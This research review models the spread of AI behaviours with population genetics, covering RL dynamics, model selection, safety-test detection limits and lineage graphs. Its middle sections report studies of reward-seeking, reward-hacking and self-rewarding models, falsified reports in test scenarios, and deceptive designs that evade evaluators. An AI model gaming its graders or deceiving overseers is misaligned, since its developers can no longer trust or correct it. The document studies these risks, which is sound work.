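| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy changed in the direction given by the sign of J, but the equation predicted the speed much less accurately. Accuracy at J = −0.1 should at first have changed less than a third as fast as at J = 0.3. Instead, it fell by 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and rose by only 1.8 and 3.2 points with the two graders at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering J further. The runs were also too short to test their prediction that every grader with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy and that noise affects only how long this takes.

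### Why a rare behaviour is slow to take off

The squared terms in the equation matter a great deal for rare behaviours. They give it two factors of p(1 − p), while the standard replicator equation has one. The first arises because training compares good responses with bad ones, and a rare type seldom appears in the comparison. The second arises because a given change in a response's underlying score has little effect on its probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

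If the remaining terms are constant and equal to c, a favoured behaviour takes about 9.2/c to rise from 1 in 10,000 to one half under the standard equation, and about 10,000/c under the squared version. Starting from 1 in 100,000 adds only 2.3/c to the first time but multiplies the second by ten. Developers therefore have much longer to notice a harmful behaviour while it is rare under the squared version.

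Removing a rare behaviour is slow for the same reason. If the grader sometimes rejects good responses, the bad share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. Reducing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 then takes nine times as long as all the training up to that point. Developers often penalise a model for departing from a reference model, which stops the decline above zero. When J is negative, the same penalty prevents the bad behaviour from taking over completely.

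GRPO also differs from Ferbach and colleagues' model in how it affects equally rewarded responses, which keep their relative shares in that model. In the equations for GRPO, the more common of two successful methods grows relative to the other as long as some responses still fail. A rare harmful method that succeeds no more often than a common harmless one therefore tends to disappear rather than merely drift. The research group Geodesic describes a similar rich-get-richer effect in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

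A behaviour that never appears in the sampled responses can't be rewarded. The coding experiment sampled about 164,000 responses in two passes through the problems. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have appeared about 16 times, but one with a probability of 1 in 10 million would have had less than a 2% chance of appearing. Training on other responses might still make such a behaviour more common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation for large models in which training on one response also changes the probability of related ones, including responses to other prompts.

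The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides the best measurement of these dynamics so far, using ideas from population genetics. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward, expressed in standard deviations. The researchers fitted the learning constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, which was better than a prediction that used only the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts. With the same constant, they could also predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

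In the Beam equation, average reward rises at a rate proportional to the reward's standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards, this is the standard replicator form, without the extra factor of p(1 − p) that gives Rad and colleagues' version its squared law. Rad and colleagues also recover the standard form when each update includes a penalty on how far it moves the model, so it would be unwise to rely on the squared law as protection against rare harmful behaviours. In a large network, similar prompts can also reinforce the same habit together, so the habit may grow much faster than it would in a model that treats prompts separately.

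### When the reward is uninformative

At J = 0, the average equation predicts no change, but a real training run uses a finite number of responses, so a grader that guesses at random will sometimes reward more of one type than another. Rad and colleagues show that these random deviations have the same mathematical form as Wright-Fisher drift. Their typical size is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of responses per prompt, so quadrupling G halves them.

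Details of the training algorithm could also change a model's behaviour even when the reward is uninformative. GRPO, for example, uses clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping doesn't affect the average direction of change when updates are small, but their calculation doesn't cover large updates.

The five coding runs with J = 0 gained 0.6 percentage points on average, which is consistent with little or no systematic change. This average is weak evidence about drift, because random changes in the five runs would partly cancel out. Measuring drift would require knowing how far apart the runs ended up.

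Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, compared many runs in this way, but with a reward that depended on the model's own answers. A model with 2 billion parameters scored each of its answers from 0 to 9 and received that score as the reward. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts, with 30 random seeds for each of two ways of asking for the score. After 600 steps, the models all differed to some extent. Some claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one earned high scores by stating that its answer deserved full marks.

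Zhong describes the study as a toy project, and the personalities were mostly strange rather than harmful. The differences are too large for neutral drift alone to explain. More probably, small accidents early in training changed both the answers and how the model evaluated them, and selection then amplified these changes. Developers who see a trait in one run therefore can't assume that the same training would produce it again.

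### Selection for strategies that work everywhere

A reward may also favour a general way of thinking that produces many different high-scoring responses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training favours patterns of thought that cause their own selection through the behaviour they produce. Researchers worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does it, even when its users or developers want something else.

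Selection cannot distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could each lead a model to perform almost perfectly. The model might want reward or something close to it, perform well as a means to a different long-term goal, or have a collection of habits that happen to produce high scores. Which one emerges would depend on how easily training finds and reinforces each, just as a learner's prior determines what it infers from ambiguous data.

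Redwood Research argues that training against visible reward-seeking could make matters worse. If developers remove every model that openly manipulates its reward, the remaining models may include some that want influence and would give up reward to keep it. This argument is theoretical and concerns idealised motives. A later post on the same framework, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

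*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why diverse training could help rare reward-seeking spread. In each training environment, a response either reasons about the reward or relies on skills specific to that environment. Reasoning about the reward works better at first, but the specific skills improve with training. If they catch up before reward-seeking has spread, its advantage disappears and it stays rare. When training includes many environments, each one reinforces the same habit of reasoning about the reward, while the specific skills have to develop separately in each. Reward-seeking can then spread before those skills catch up.

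The critical number of environments follows an approximate power law in the starting probability, so each tenfold reduction in that probability multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. Rarity therefore gives only limited protection if developers keep making training more diverse. This result depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and carrying over between environments at least as well as local skills do. Researchers need to measure both in real models.

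Trait Selection Decomposition is Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who published it in December 2026, verified it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

### Measuring reward-seeking in real models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to their graders. They took several checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from one capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks.

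One copy's documents described graders who rewarded a particular coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model followed the graders, its two copies would write code in different styles, and the size of the difference measured how far it followed the graders over the other authority. Without this contrast, a model might use the graders' preferred style simply because the documents had made it familiar.

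The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference stayed small and changed less over training. The coding styles were harmless, but the researchers also tested honesty in two scenarios. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. In the other, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The early checkpoint behaved similarly whatever it believed the grader rewarded, while the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on that belief.

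The method was checked on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its reward. The gap for one coding style was 86 points in that version, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. Three other models had each been trained to please a different authority, and each showed its largest gap for that authority.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased in that run, but it doesn't show how rare the tendency was at the start or which of the mechanisms in the toy models caused the increase. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement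 learning doesn't always have this effect.

Training can also spread desirable general strategies. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in areas the training did not cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Because reinforced habits tend to generalise, developers could use rewards to spread a rare good behaviour, if their graders can distinguish it from an imitation that merely scores well.

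## Selection between models when developers choose a parent

Rewards during training change how often a single model shows a behaviour. Developers then choose which finished models to build on, and a chosen model passes on all its behaviours, including those that had nothing to do with the choice. A model's fitness at this stage depends on its benchmark scores, user demand, running costs and safety test results. Chance can change how common a behaviour is much faster here than in a training set, because a developer may build an entire generation from one parent.

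### How one choice can fix a defect

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate checkpoints, one of which occasionally gives dangerous advice. The developer picks the candidate with the best coding score and builds every model of the next generation from it. If the defect is unrelated to the score, it has a 5% chance of spreading to that whole generation, and otherwise it disappears.

The 5% chance of fixation is the usual 1/N for a neutral variant, but fixation is much faster here. In a Wright-Fisher population of 20, a neutral variant that fixes takes about 40 generations on average. Here one model leaves all the descendants, so the effective population size is one and a variant can fix in a single generation.

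Training more candidates doesn't reduce the risk if each has the same chance of acquiring a defect. If that chance is 5%, the chosen model has a defect 5% of the time, whether developers pick it from 20 candidates or 200. The risk grows over generations if each generation's candidates can acquire new defects and nobody removes the old ones. After ten generations, the chance that the lineage has at least one defect is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

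Keeping several parents gives the developer more time to notice a defect. If the four best candidates each supply a quarter of the next generation, the carrier is among them 20% of the time, and when it is, three quarters of the new models are still clean. A neutral defect still has a 5% chance of eventually taking over, but until then the developer has clean models to return to.

### Hitchhiking

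A defect is more likely to spread to every model in a population if the model that carries it also has traits that lead developers to choose it as a parent. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. A variant that does nothing for its carrier can spread because it lies near an advantageous one on the same chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both. Sexual reproduction gradually separates such pairs by reshuffling chromosomes, but copying a weight file involves no reshuffling, so the copy inherits all of the chosen model's behaviours, including the defect.

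One training change can cause both the success and the defect. For example, a dataset of confident expert answers might raise a model's benchmark score but also teach it to leave out safety warnings. The table shows the effect, assuming the 20 scores are normally distributed and the change shifts only the carrier's expected score.

| Shift in the carrier's score | Chance that the defect fixes |
|---|---|
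| One standard deviation down | 0.5% |
| Half a standard deviation down | 1.8% |
| None | 5% |
| Half a standard deviation up | 12% |
| One standard deviation up | 23% |

A shift of one standard deviation would be hard to notice among 20 candidates, but it makes the defect more than four times as likely to become fixed. This can happen even if the missing warnings contributed nothing to the score.

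### When testing removes a rare behaviour

Safety tests select against a harmful behaviour only if they find it. If the behaviour appears on a fraction q of prompts and a developer tests n prompts drawn at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

D = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose the developer discards any candidate that gives dangerous advice during testing, then picks the highest-scoring of the rest. If the defect is unrelated to the score, the developer now picks the carrier with probability (1 − D)/20. The table shows the results for 10,000 test prompts.

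| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of detection | Chance that it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 4.95% |

If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, the test barely changes its odds of being chosen as a parent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that such a model would still produce about one harmful answer a day if it received a million queries a day. To have a 95% chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs at rate q, a developer needs about 3/q test prompts, or three million in this case.

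Testing gives a carrier a relative fitness of 1 − D, so its selection coefficient is s = −D, or about −nq when nq is small. A harmful behaviour is therefore nearly neutral when Nₑnq is well below 1.

In a Wright-Fisher population of 100 models, each tested on 10,000 new prompts, the boundary between behaviours that testing tends to remove and those that spread or die out mostly by chance lies near a rate of 1 in 1 million prompts. At that rate, a behaviour that starts in one model has a 0.32% chance of taking over the population, compared with 1% without testing. The chance is below 1 in 100 million for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, and 0.90% for one that occurs once in 10 million. When one winner founds each generation, the effective population size (Nₑ) is about one and the boundary moves to about 1 in 10,000, because a behaviour then has to escape detection only once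 to take over, rather than in many models over many generations.

Testing can still find a defect after it has spread to every current model, but the developer then needs an older checkpoint without the defect to return to. If each of ten generations is tested on 10,000 new prompts, the combined chance of finding a behaviour that appears on 1 in 100,000 prompts is 63%. If the developer reuses the same prompts, later tests may add almost nothing, because a descendant that behaves like its parent will pass the tests its parent passed.

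Selection is weaker still if developers tolerate a few failures. Suppose they discard a model only if it gives at least five dangerous answers in 10,000. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in that test, but only a 0.4% chance of appearing five or more times.

A commercial advantage can also outweigh the effect of testing. If carriers get 5% more descendants because users like them, their relative fitness is 1.05 × (1 − D). With 10,000 test prompts, this exceeds 1 for any behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000, so testing would slow its spread but not reverse it.

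### Estimating behaviours too rare to sample

Angell and colleagues tested how much harmful behaviour developers can miss by checking only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models into complying. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

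More sampling could also change which model a developer chooses. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on the single-answer test, but reached only 64% after 10,000 samples. When nearly every candidate has some chance of giving a harmful answer, the developer has to compare rates rather than just separate carriers from clean models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

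To estimate these probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They steered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version of it, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the model being tested to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

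If the same gain applied to the safety test above, 10,000 samples would be as effective as 100,000 to 200,000. The chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 samples would rise from 9.5% to between 63% and 86%. But the method estimates the risk for a given prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer still needs to test a wide range of prompts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own candidates.

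*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and answers. It finds the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generates variations that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeats this with a higher severity threshold. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps gives the overall probability of behaviour that reaches the final threshold. If each step keeps the worst tenth, four steps correspond to a probability of 1 in 10,000.

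They applied it to ten open-weight models and two frontier models, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The behaviours were excessively long answers and, for the open models, endless repetition, which are costly but not usually dangerous. The prompts were artificial sequences of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use. The method also relies on the behaviour varying in severity, so it would be less useful for one that appears in full without warning.

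Developers can also extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicted how often queries in a larger set would exceed a level of risk that no test query had reached. The forecasts used the probability of particular keywords in harmful answers, which is easier to measure than the probability of a complete harmful answer. Developers could use such forecasts to reject a parent before its rare failures appear, provided the test prompts resemble those the model will receive.

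### When models design their successors

Selection becomes harder to predict if AI systems design their own successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris assumes that humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, but don't control what the system designs. Genetic mutations are usually small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might redesign its successor completely. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an infinite tree in which a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

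Let fₘ be the fitness that humans assign to design m, and Qₙₘ the probability that m produces design n. If yₘ(t) is the amount of design m in generation t, the amount of n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = sum over m of Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

A design's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which its line of descendants grows each generation. If Zₙ(s) is the total size of that line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows, where the limit exists.

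For example, design A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Design B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After ten generations, A's line still has size 3, while B's has grown to 2^9 = 512. B's line takes over because its lineage exponent is 2 and A's is 1. A developer who judged the two designs only by their current performance would have expected A's line to take over. A harmful trait could spread in the same way from a mediocre model that happened to design very successful successors.

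If every child is an exact copy of its parent, average fitness never falls, because fitter designs leave more copies. It can fall if developers redesign the children. In the simplest case, each design produces exactly one new design, which is worse than the last, and selection can't stop the decline because there is never an alternative to select.

Harris proves that fitness converges to its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every design has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. Locked copies preserve every good design once it has appeared, so worse designs eventually lose ground to them. A weaker condition, that at least a fraction η of each design's offspring are as fit as their parent, guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is at least η times the maximum.

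Convergence to high fitness isn't necessarily good for people. Harris considers the case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently and the locking conditions hold, both converge to their highest reachable values, because total fitness can't reach its maximum while either part is below its own.

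The result holds even if deception raises fitness only slightly, but deceptive designs then spread more slowly. If deception raised fitness by 10%, they would take about 97 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half of the population. Harris's equations track average amounts, so they leave out the possibility that a rare design dies out by chance. In a finite population, a design with a 10% advantage and a single carrier would usually die out this way.

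The result also depends on the assumption that deception and capability are independent. If deceiving evaluators made a system worse at its real work, the combination of maximum deception and maximum capability might not exist. The model also doesn't allow designs to merge, communicate or respond to what humans do. The result shows a risk in one way of choosing parents and is not a forecast. Harris suggests assigning computing power by objective measures such as performance on well-defined tasks. This could still encourage systems to exploit flaws in the measures, but it would remove the reward for fooling human judges.

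A population close to maximum fitness may still be unsafe if a single bad system can do enormous damage. Harris proves that the expected benefit to people converges along with fitness if the average benefit at each fitness level is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. If the possible harm has no limit, a share of bad designs that shrinks toward zero could still dominate the expected outcome.

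### When the test measures the wrong thing

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a simpler process, in which developers choose parents by their results on an alignment test. Each AI model has a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a test signal, which affects the model's score, and a true value, which represents its real effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its test score and β is the strength of selection.

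If signals and values follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero with correlation ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% if the test is uninformative (ρ = 0) and still 10% if the correlation is 0.8. In simulations without mutation, the final share averaged 35% when ρ was 0 and fell to zero when ρ was 1. Changing the strength of selection mostly affected how quickly a population settled rather than how deceptive it became, so choosing more strictly by test score did little good unless the test improved.

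In another simulation, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and negative value, whichever cluster it came from. Selection therefore can't be responsible for the whole difference.

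Test scores rose much further when mutation randomly replaced some inherited beliefs. With the strongest selection tested, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, while true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger. When similar beliefs also tended to respond to the same questions, beliefs with a weak test signal could "piggy back" on those with a strong one. Eicher compares this to genetic linkage, the basis of hitchhiking.

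No single remedy worked well. An improving evaluator reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Updating the test questions alone reduced true value. Combining both with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. These abstract beliefs are also far simpler than the behaviour of a real model.

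In Harris's model, deception adds to fitness, so selection favours it directly. In Eicher's, a deceptive belief has no advantage over an honest one with the same test signal, so luck and the starting proportions determine which survives. A better test helps by giving the two beliefs different signals.

### Natural selection or domestication

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He argues that exact copying is unnecessary because imitation and reuse of data also preserve traits.

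Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour selfish systems. A system is selfish in this sense if its behaviour spreads its own traits at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a system instructed to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, and would generally perform better. More people could also adopt a system merely because it appears useful. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less scrupulous systems could displace them.

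Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have produced many docile and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses the parents.

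They regard current AI systems as domesticated because humans control their reproduction by deciding which ones to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones. They also agree that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if the systems went feral, meaning they reproduced and competed without human control.

A system that understood how humans were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Natural selection could produce such deception only if the deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's model partly answers this objection, because it requires no initial selfishness or intention to deceive, only that some designs happen to mislead evaluators and have more descendants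 as a result.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry draw a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's, between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. But they think the domestication analogy is too reassuring, because farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or fur that didn't affect human control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might. They also argue that when users and competitors can copy and modify open-weight models, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

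In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about general-purpose systems that can write code and act on the internet. The reply about open models is more persuasive. Many breeders with different tastes are still selecting models, but their variety makes it less likely that all models will develop the same trait. Some of them may still want harmful traits, as Boudry acknowledges.

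The disagreement most relevant to rare behaviours is about testing. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can fail because evaluators judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, so they have limited ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that this is probably true and carries some risk, but that breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics.

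The detection figures support Müller and colleagues. A breeder can remove aggression from dogs because aggressive dogs show it often enough to notice. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts, so the selection pressure against it is also only about 1%. A widely used model may receive a million prompts in a day. Human control over reproduction therefore gives little protection against failures this rare, even if it prevents the open selfishness that Hendrycks fears.

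Boudry also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because deceiving them doesn't affect whether it propagates. That is too strong where developers use human ratings to choose the next parent, since a model that misled its raters could leave more descendants. How often this happens has to be measured, but the dispute has so far relied mainly on analogies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. For rare failures, one useful measurement would be the lowest failure rate that a developer's tests can reliably detect before a model becomes a parent.

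## How the pattern of who descends from whom changes the odds

The fixation formulas assume that any model can become the parent of any new one, which is rarely true in model families. Thousands of developers may fine-tune a public base model, but the next base model seldom starts from one of their fine-tunes. Depending on which models can descend from which, a behaviour with a given advantage may be nearly twice as likely to take over as in a well-mixed population, or may have no chance.

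In evolutionary graph theory, which studies these patterns, Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak's *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005) places each member of a population on a node of a network. A node might stand for a company that keeps one model in service, and an arrow from A to B means a copy of A's model can replace B's. At each step, the process picks a model, with carriers r times as likely to be picked as non-carriers, and sends a copy along one of that node's arrows. If every node has an arrow to every other, this is the Moran process.

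### Patterns that leave the odds unchanged

Lieberman and colleagues call a node hot if copies from elsewhere often replace its model, and cold if they rarely do. Their isothermal theorem shows that a single carrier at a random node has the same chance of fixation as in the Moran process if all nodes have the same temperature. Suppose 100 companies form a ring and each can pass its model only to the next. A behaviour with a 10% advantage that starts in one company has a 9.1% chance of taking over, the same as if each company could pass its model to any other.

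The proof is short when every node has the same number of arrows in and out. The number of arrows from carriers to non-carriers then equals the number from non-carriers to carriers, however the carriers are arranged. Copies travel along each arrow from a carrier r times as often as along each arrow from a non-carrier, so the number of carriers is always r times as likely to rise as to fall. This gives the same random walk as before. The 2005 paper also stated the converse, that only isothermal networks give the Moran result, but Galanis and colleagues found a counterexample.

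Takeo Maruyama had already adapted the Moran process to subdivided populations, and *Evolutionary regime transitions in structured populations* describes the 2005 model as a rediscovery of that work for general networks. Maruyama found that, under constant selection, subdivision does not change the chance of a trait taking over. If ten companies each keep ten models and copy from one another at equal rates, the behaviour has a 9.1% chance of spreading to all the models, whether the companies exchange models daily or yearly. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* explains the condition behind such results, called conservative migration, in which exchange moves carriers around without changing their overall share.

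Unbalanced exchange between groups can change a variant's odds of taking over. *Fixation probabilities in network structured meta-populations* shows that selection is weaker when two groups of different sizes rarely exchange members. When exchange is frequent, according to *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, no pattern of exchange gives a slightly advantageous variant a better chance than it would have in a well-mixed population, and its chance is lower if any group sends out more or fewer members than it takes in.

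### How a star amplifies an advantage

In a star, one central node (the hub) exchanges copies with all the others (the leaves), which don't exchange copies with each other. Lieberman and colleagues found that a carrier at a random node of a large star has a fixation chance of

(1 − r^−2)/(1 − r^−2N)

This is the Moran formula with r² in place of r. A 10% advantage (r = 1.1) therefore works like a 21% advantage, and the chance of fixation in a star of 100 models is about 17%, compared with 9.1% under the original formula. Structures that help advantageous variants and hinder disadvantageous ones are called amplifiers of selection, and those that do the opposite are called suppressors.

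The star amplifies the advantage r because each leaf is rarely overwritten. The hub spreads its copies over 99 leaves, while the leaves overwrite the hub constantly. For carriers to gain a leaf, a carrier at one leaf must first copy itself to the hub before the hub overwrites it. The new carrier at the hub must then copy itself to another leaf before a non-carrier replaces it. The advantage r counts once in each of these two steps.

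Where a behaviour starts matters even more than its advantage. In the star of 100, a carrier with r = 1.1 has a 17% chance of taking over from a leaf but only a 0.2% chance from the hub. A new behaviour usually arises during training, so it first appears in a newly made model. Leaves make 99% of the copies in this star, and all of those go to the hub. If new behaviours arise in fresh copies, their average chance of taking over is about 0.4%, compared with 9.1% in a well-mixed population. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* also reports that the star does not amplify selection when variants tend to start at the hub.

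More elaborate networks can amplify selection almost without limit. Lieberman and colleagues proposed several, including a "superstar", but later work showed that their formula for it was wrong. Galanis and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof that such networks exist. In their "megastars", the chance that an advantageous variant dies out shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory* points out that stronger amplification also slows fixation, and that the average time to fixation grows without limit as amplification increases.

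### When retirement comes first

The process described so far is called birth-death updating, because it first chooses which model to copy and then which one to replace. Death-birth updating first removes a random model, then replaces it with a copy of one of its neighbours. Each neighbour that carries the behaviour is r times as likely to be copied as each one that doesn't.

In a well-mixed population of 100, the order hardly matters. By the formula in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2015), the chance is 9.0% for r = 1.1 under death-birth updating, compared with 9.1% under birth-death updating. The order matters much more in a star, because a retired leaf has only one neighbour and must take a copy of the hub's model, however unfit. Selection then acts only when the hub retires. For a large star, the chance from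 a random starting place is about r/N.

| Relative fitness r | Well-mixed | Star, birth-death | Star, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0003% | under 0.0000001% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 17% | 1.1% |

Death-birth updating also shifts the risk to the hub. A carrier with r = 1.1 has about a 52% chance of taking over if it starts at the hub and a 0.6% chance if it starts at a leaf.

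Hindersin and Traulsen found the same reversal in small random networks with two-way links. Almost all amplified selection under birth-death updating and suppressed it under death-birth updating, although the effects were often small. They found no amplifier under death-birth updating among networks of up to 14 nodes. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) later reported some, but they are rare and amplify selection only for a limited range of advantages. The isothermal theorem also fails under death-birth updating.

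Death-birth updating better describes a company that retires a model and picks the best replacement it can get. Under birth-death updating, a popular model would displace whatever a neighbouring company was using, regardless of how good that was. This might happen if a supplier moved its customers to a new model automatically. Neither order describes a public repository well, because a new fine-tune doesn't have to replace anything. Predicting whether a hub strengthens or weakens selection against a harmful behaviour therefore requires knowing how models are replaced as well as who copies from whom.

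### Families with a single root

A star's effect on the odds also depends on copies flowing back to its hub. In most model families, copying goes one way, from a base model to its derivatives. Lieberman and colleagues call a network one-rooted if exactly one node has no incoming arrows and every other node can be reached from it. Nothing replaces the root's model, while the other nodes keep receiving copies that descend from it. A variant is therefore certain to take over if it starts at the root and cannot take over otherwise. If it starts at a random one of the N nodes, its chance is exactly 1/N, whatever its fitness.

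Selection has no influence on whether a behaviour takes over a family descended from a single base model. Suppose a base model with 99 derivatives gives dangerous advice. The behaviour will spread to the whole family even if it makes any model half as likely to be copied. If it starts in a derivative instead, it can't take over the family, even if it makes the derivative ten times as likely to be copied. It could remain common for a long time among derivatives that copy from each other, but new copies of the clean base model would keep arriving. Lieberman and colleagues compare this to a company in which only the chief executive's ideas prevail.

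If a network has two or more roots, such as a repository with several independent base models, no variant can reach fixation, meaning spread to every model. A defect in one base model can reach fixation within that model's family but can't spread to other families, and it can't die out while the base model remains in use.

A small group at the top has almost the same effect as a single root. Suppose a developer keeps five internal models that copy from each other and supply 1,000 outside derivatives. Only a behaviour that starts in one of the five can take over, however much the derivatives compete with each other. If it has a 10% advantage, its chance of taking over is 24%, little more than the 20% it would have with no advantage. If the same behaviour starts in a random one of all 1,005 models, its chance is 0.12%, compared with 9.1% in a well-mixed population of that size.

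A defect in a base model is far more serious than the same defect in one of its derivatives. Suppose a base model has ten children, each of which has ten children, making 111 models in total. If every child keeps its parent's defects, one that arises in the base model affects all 111 models. One that arises in a child affects 11, and one that arises in a grandchild affects only that model. Finding and removing a defect before release therefore protects 111 times as many models at the base as at the bottom of the tree.

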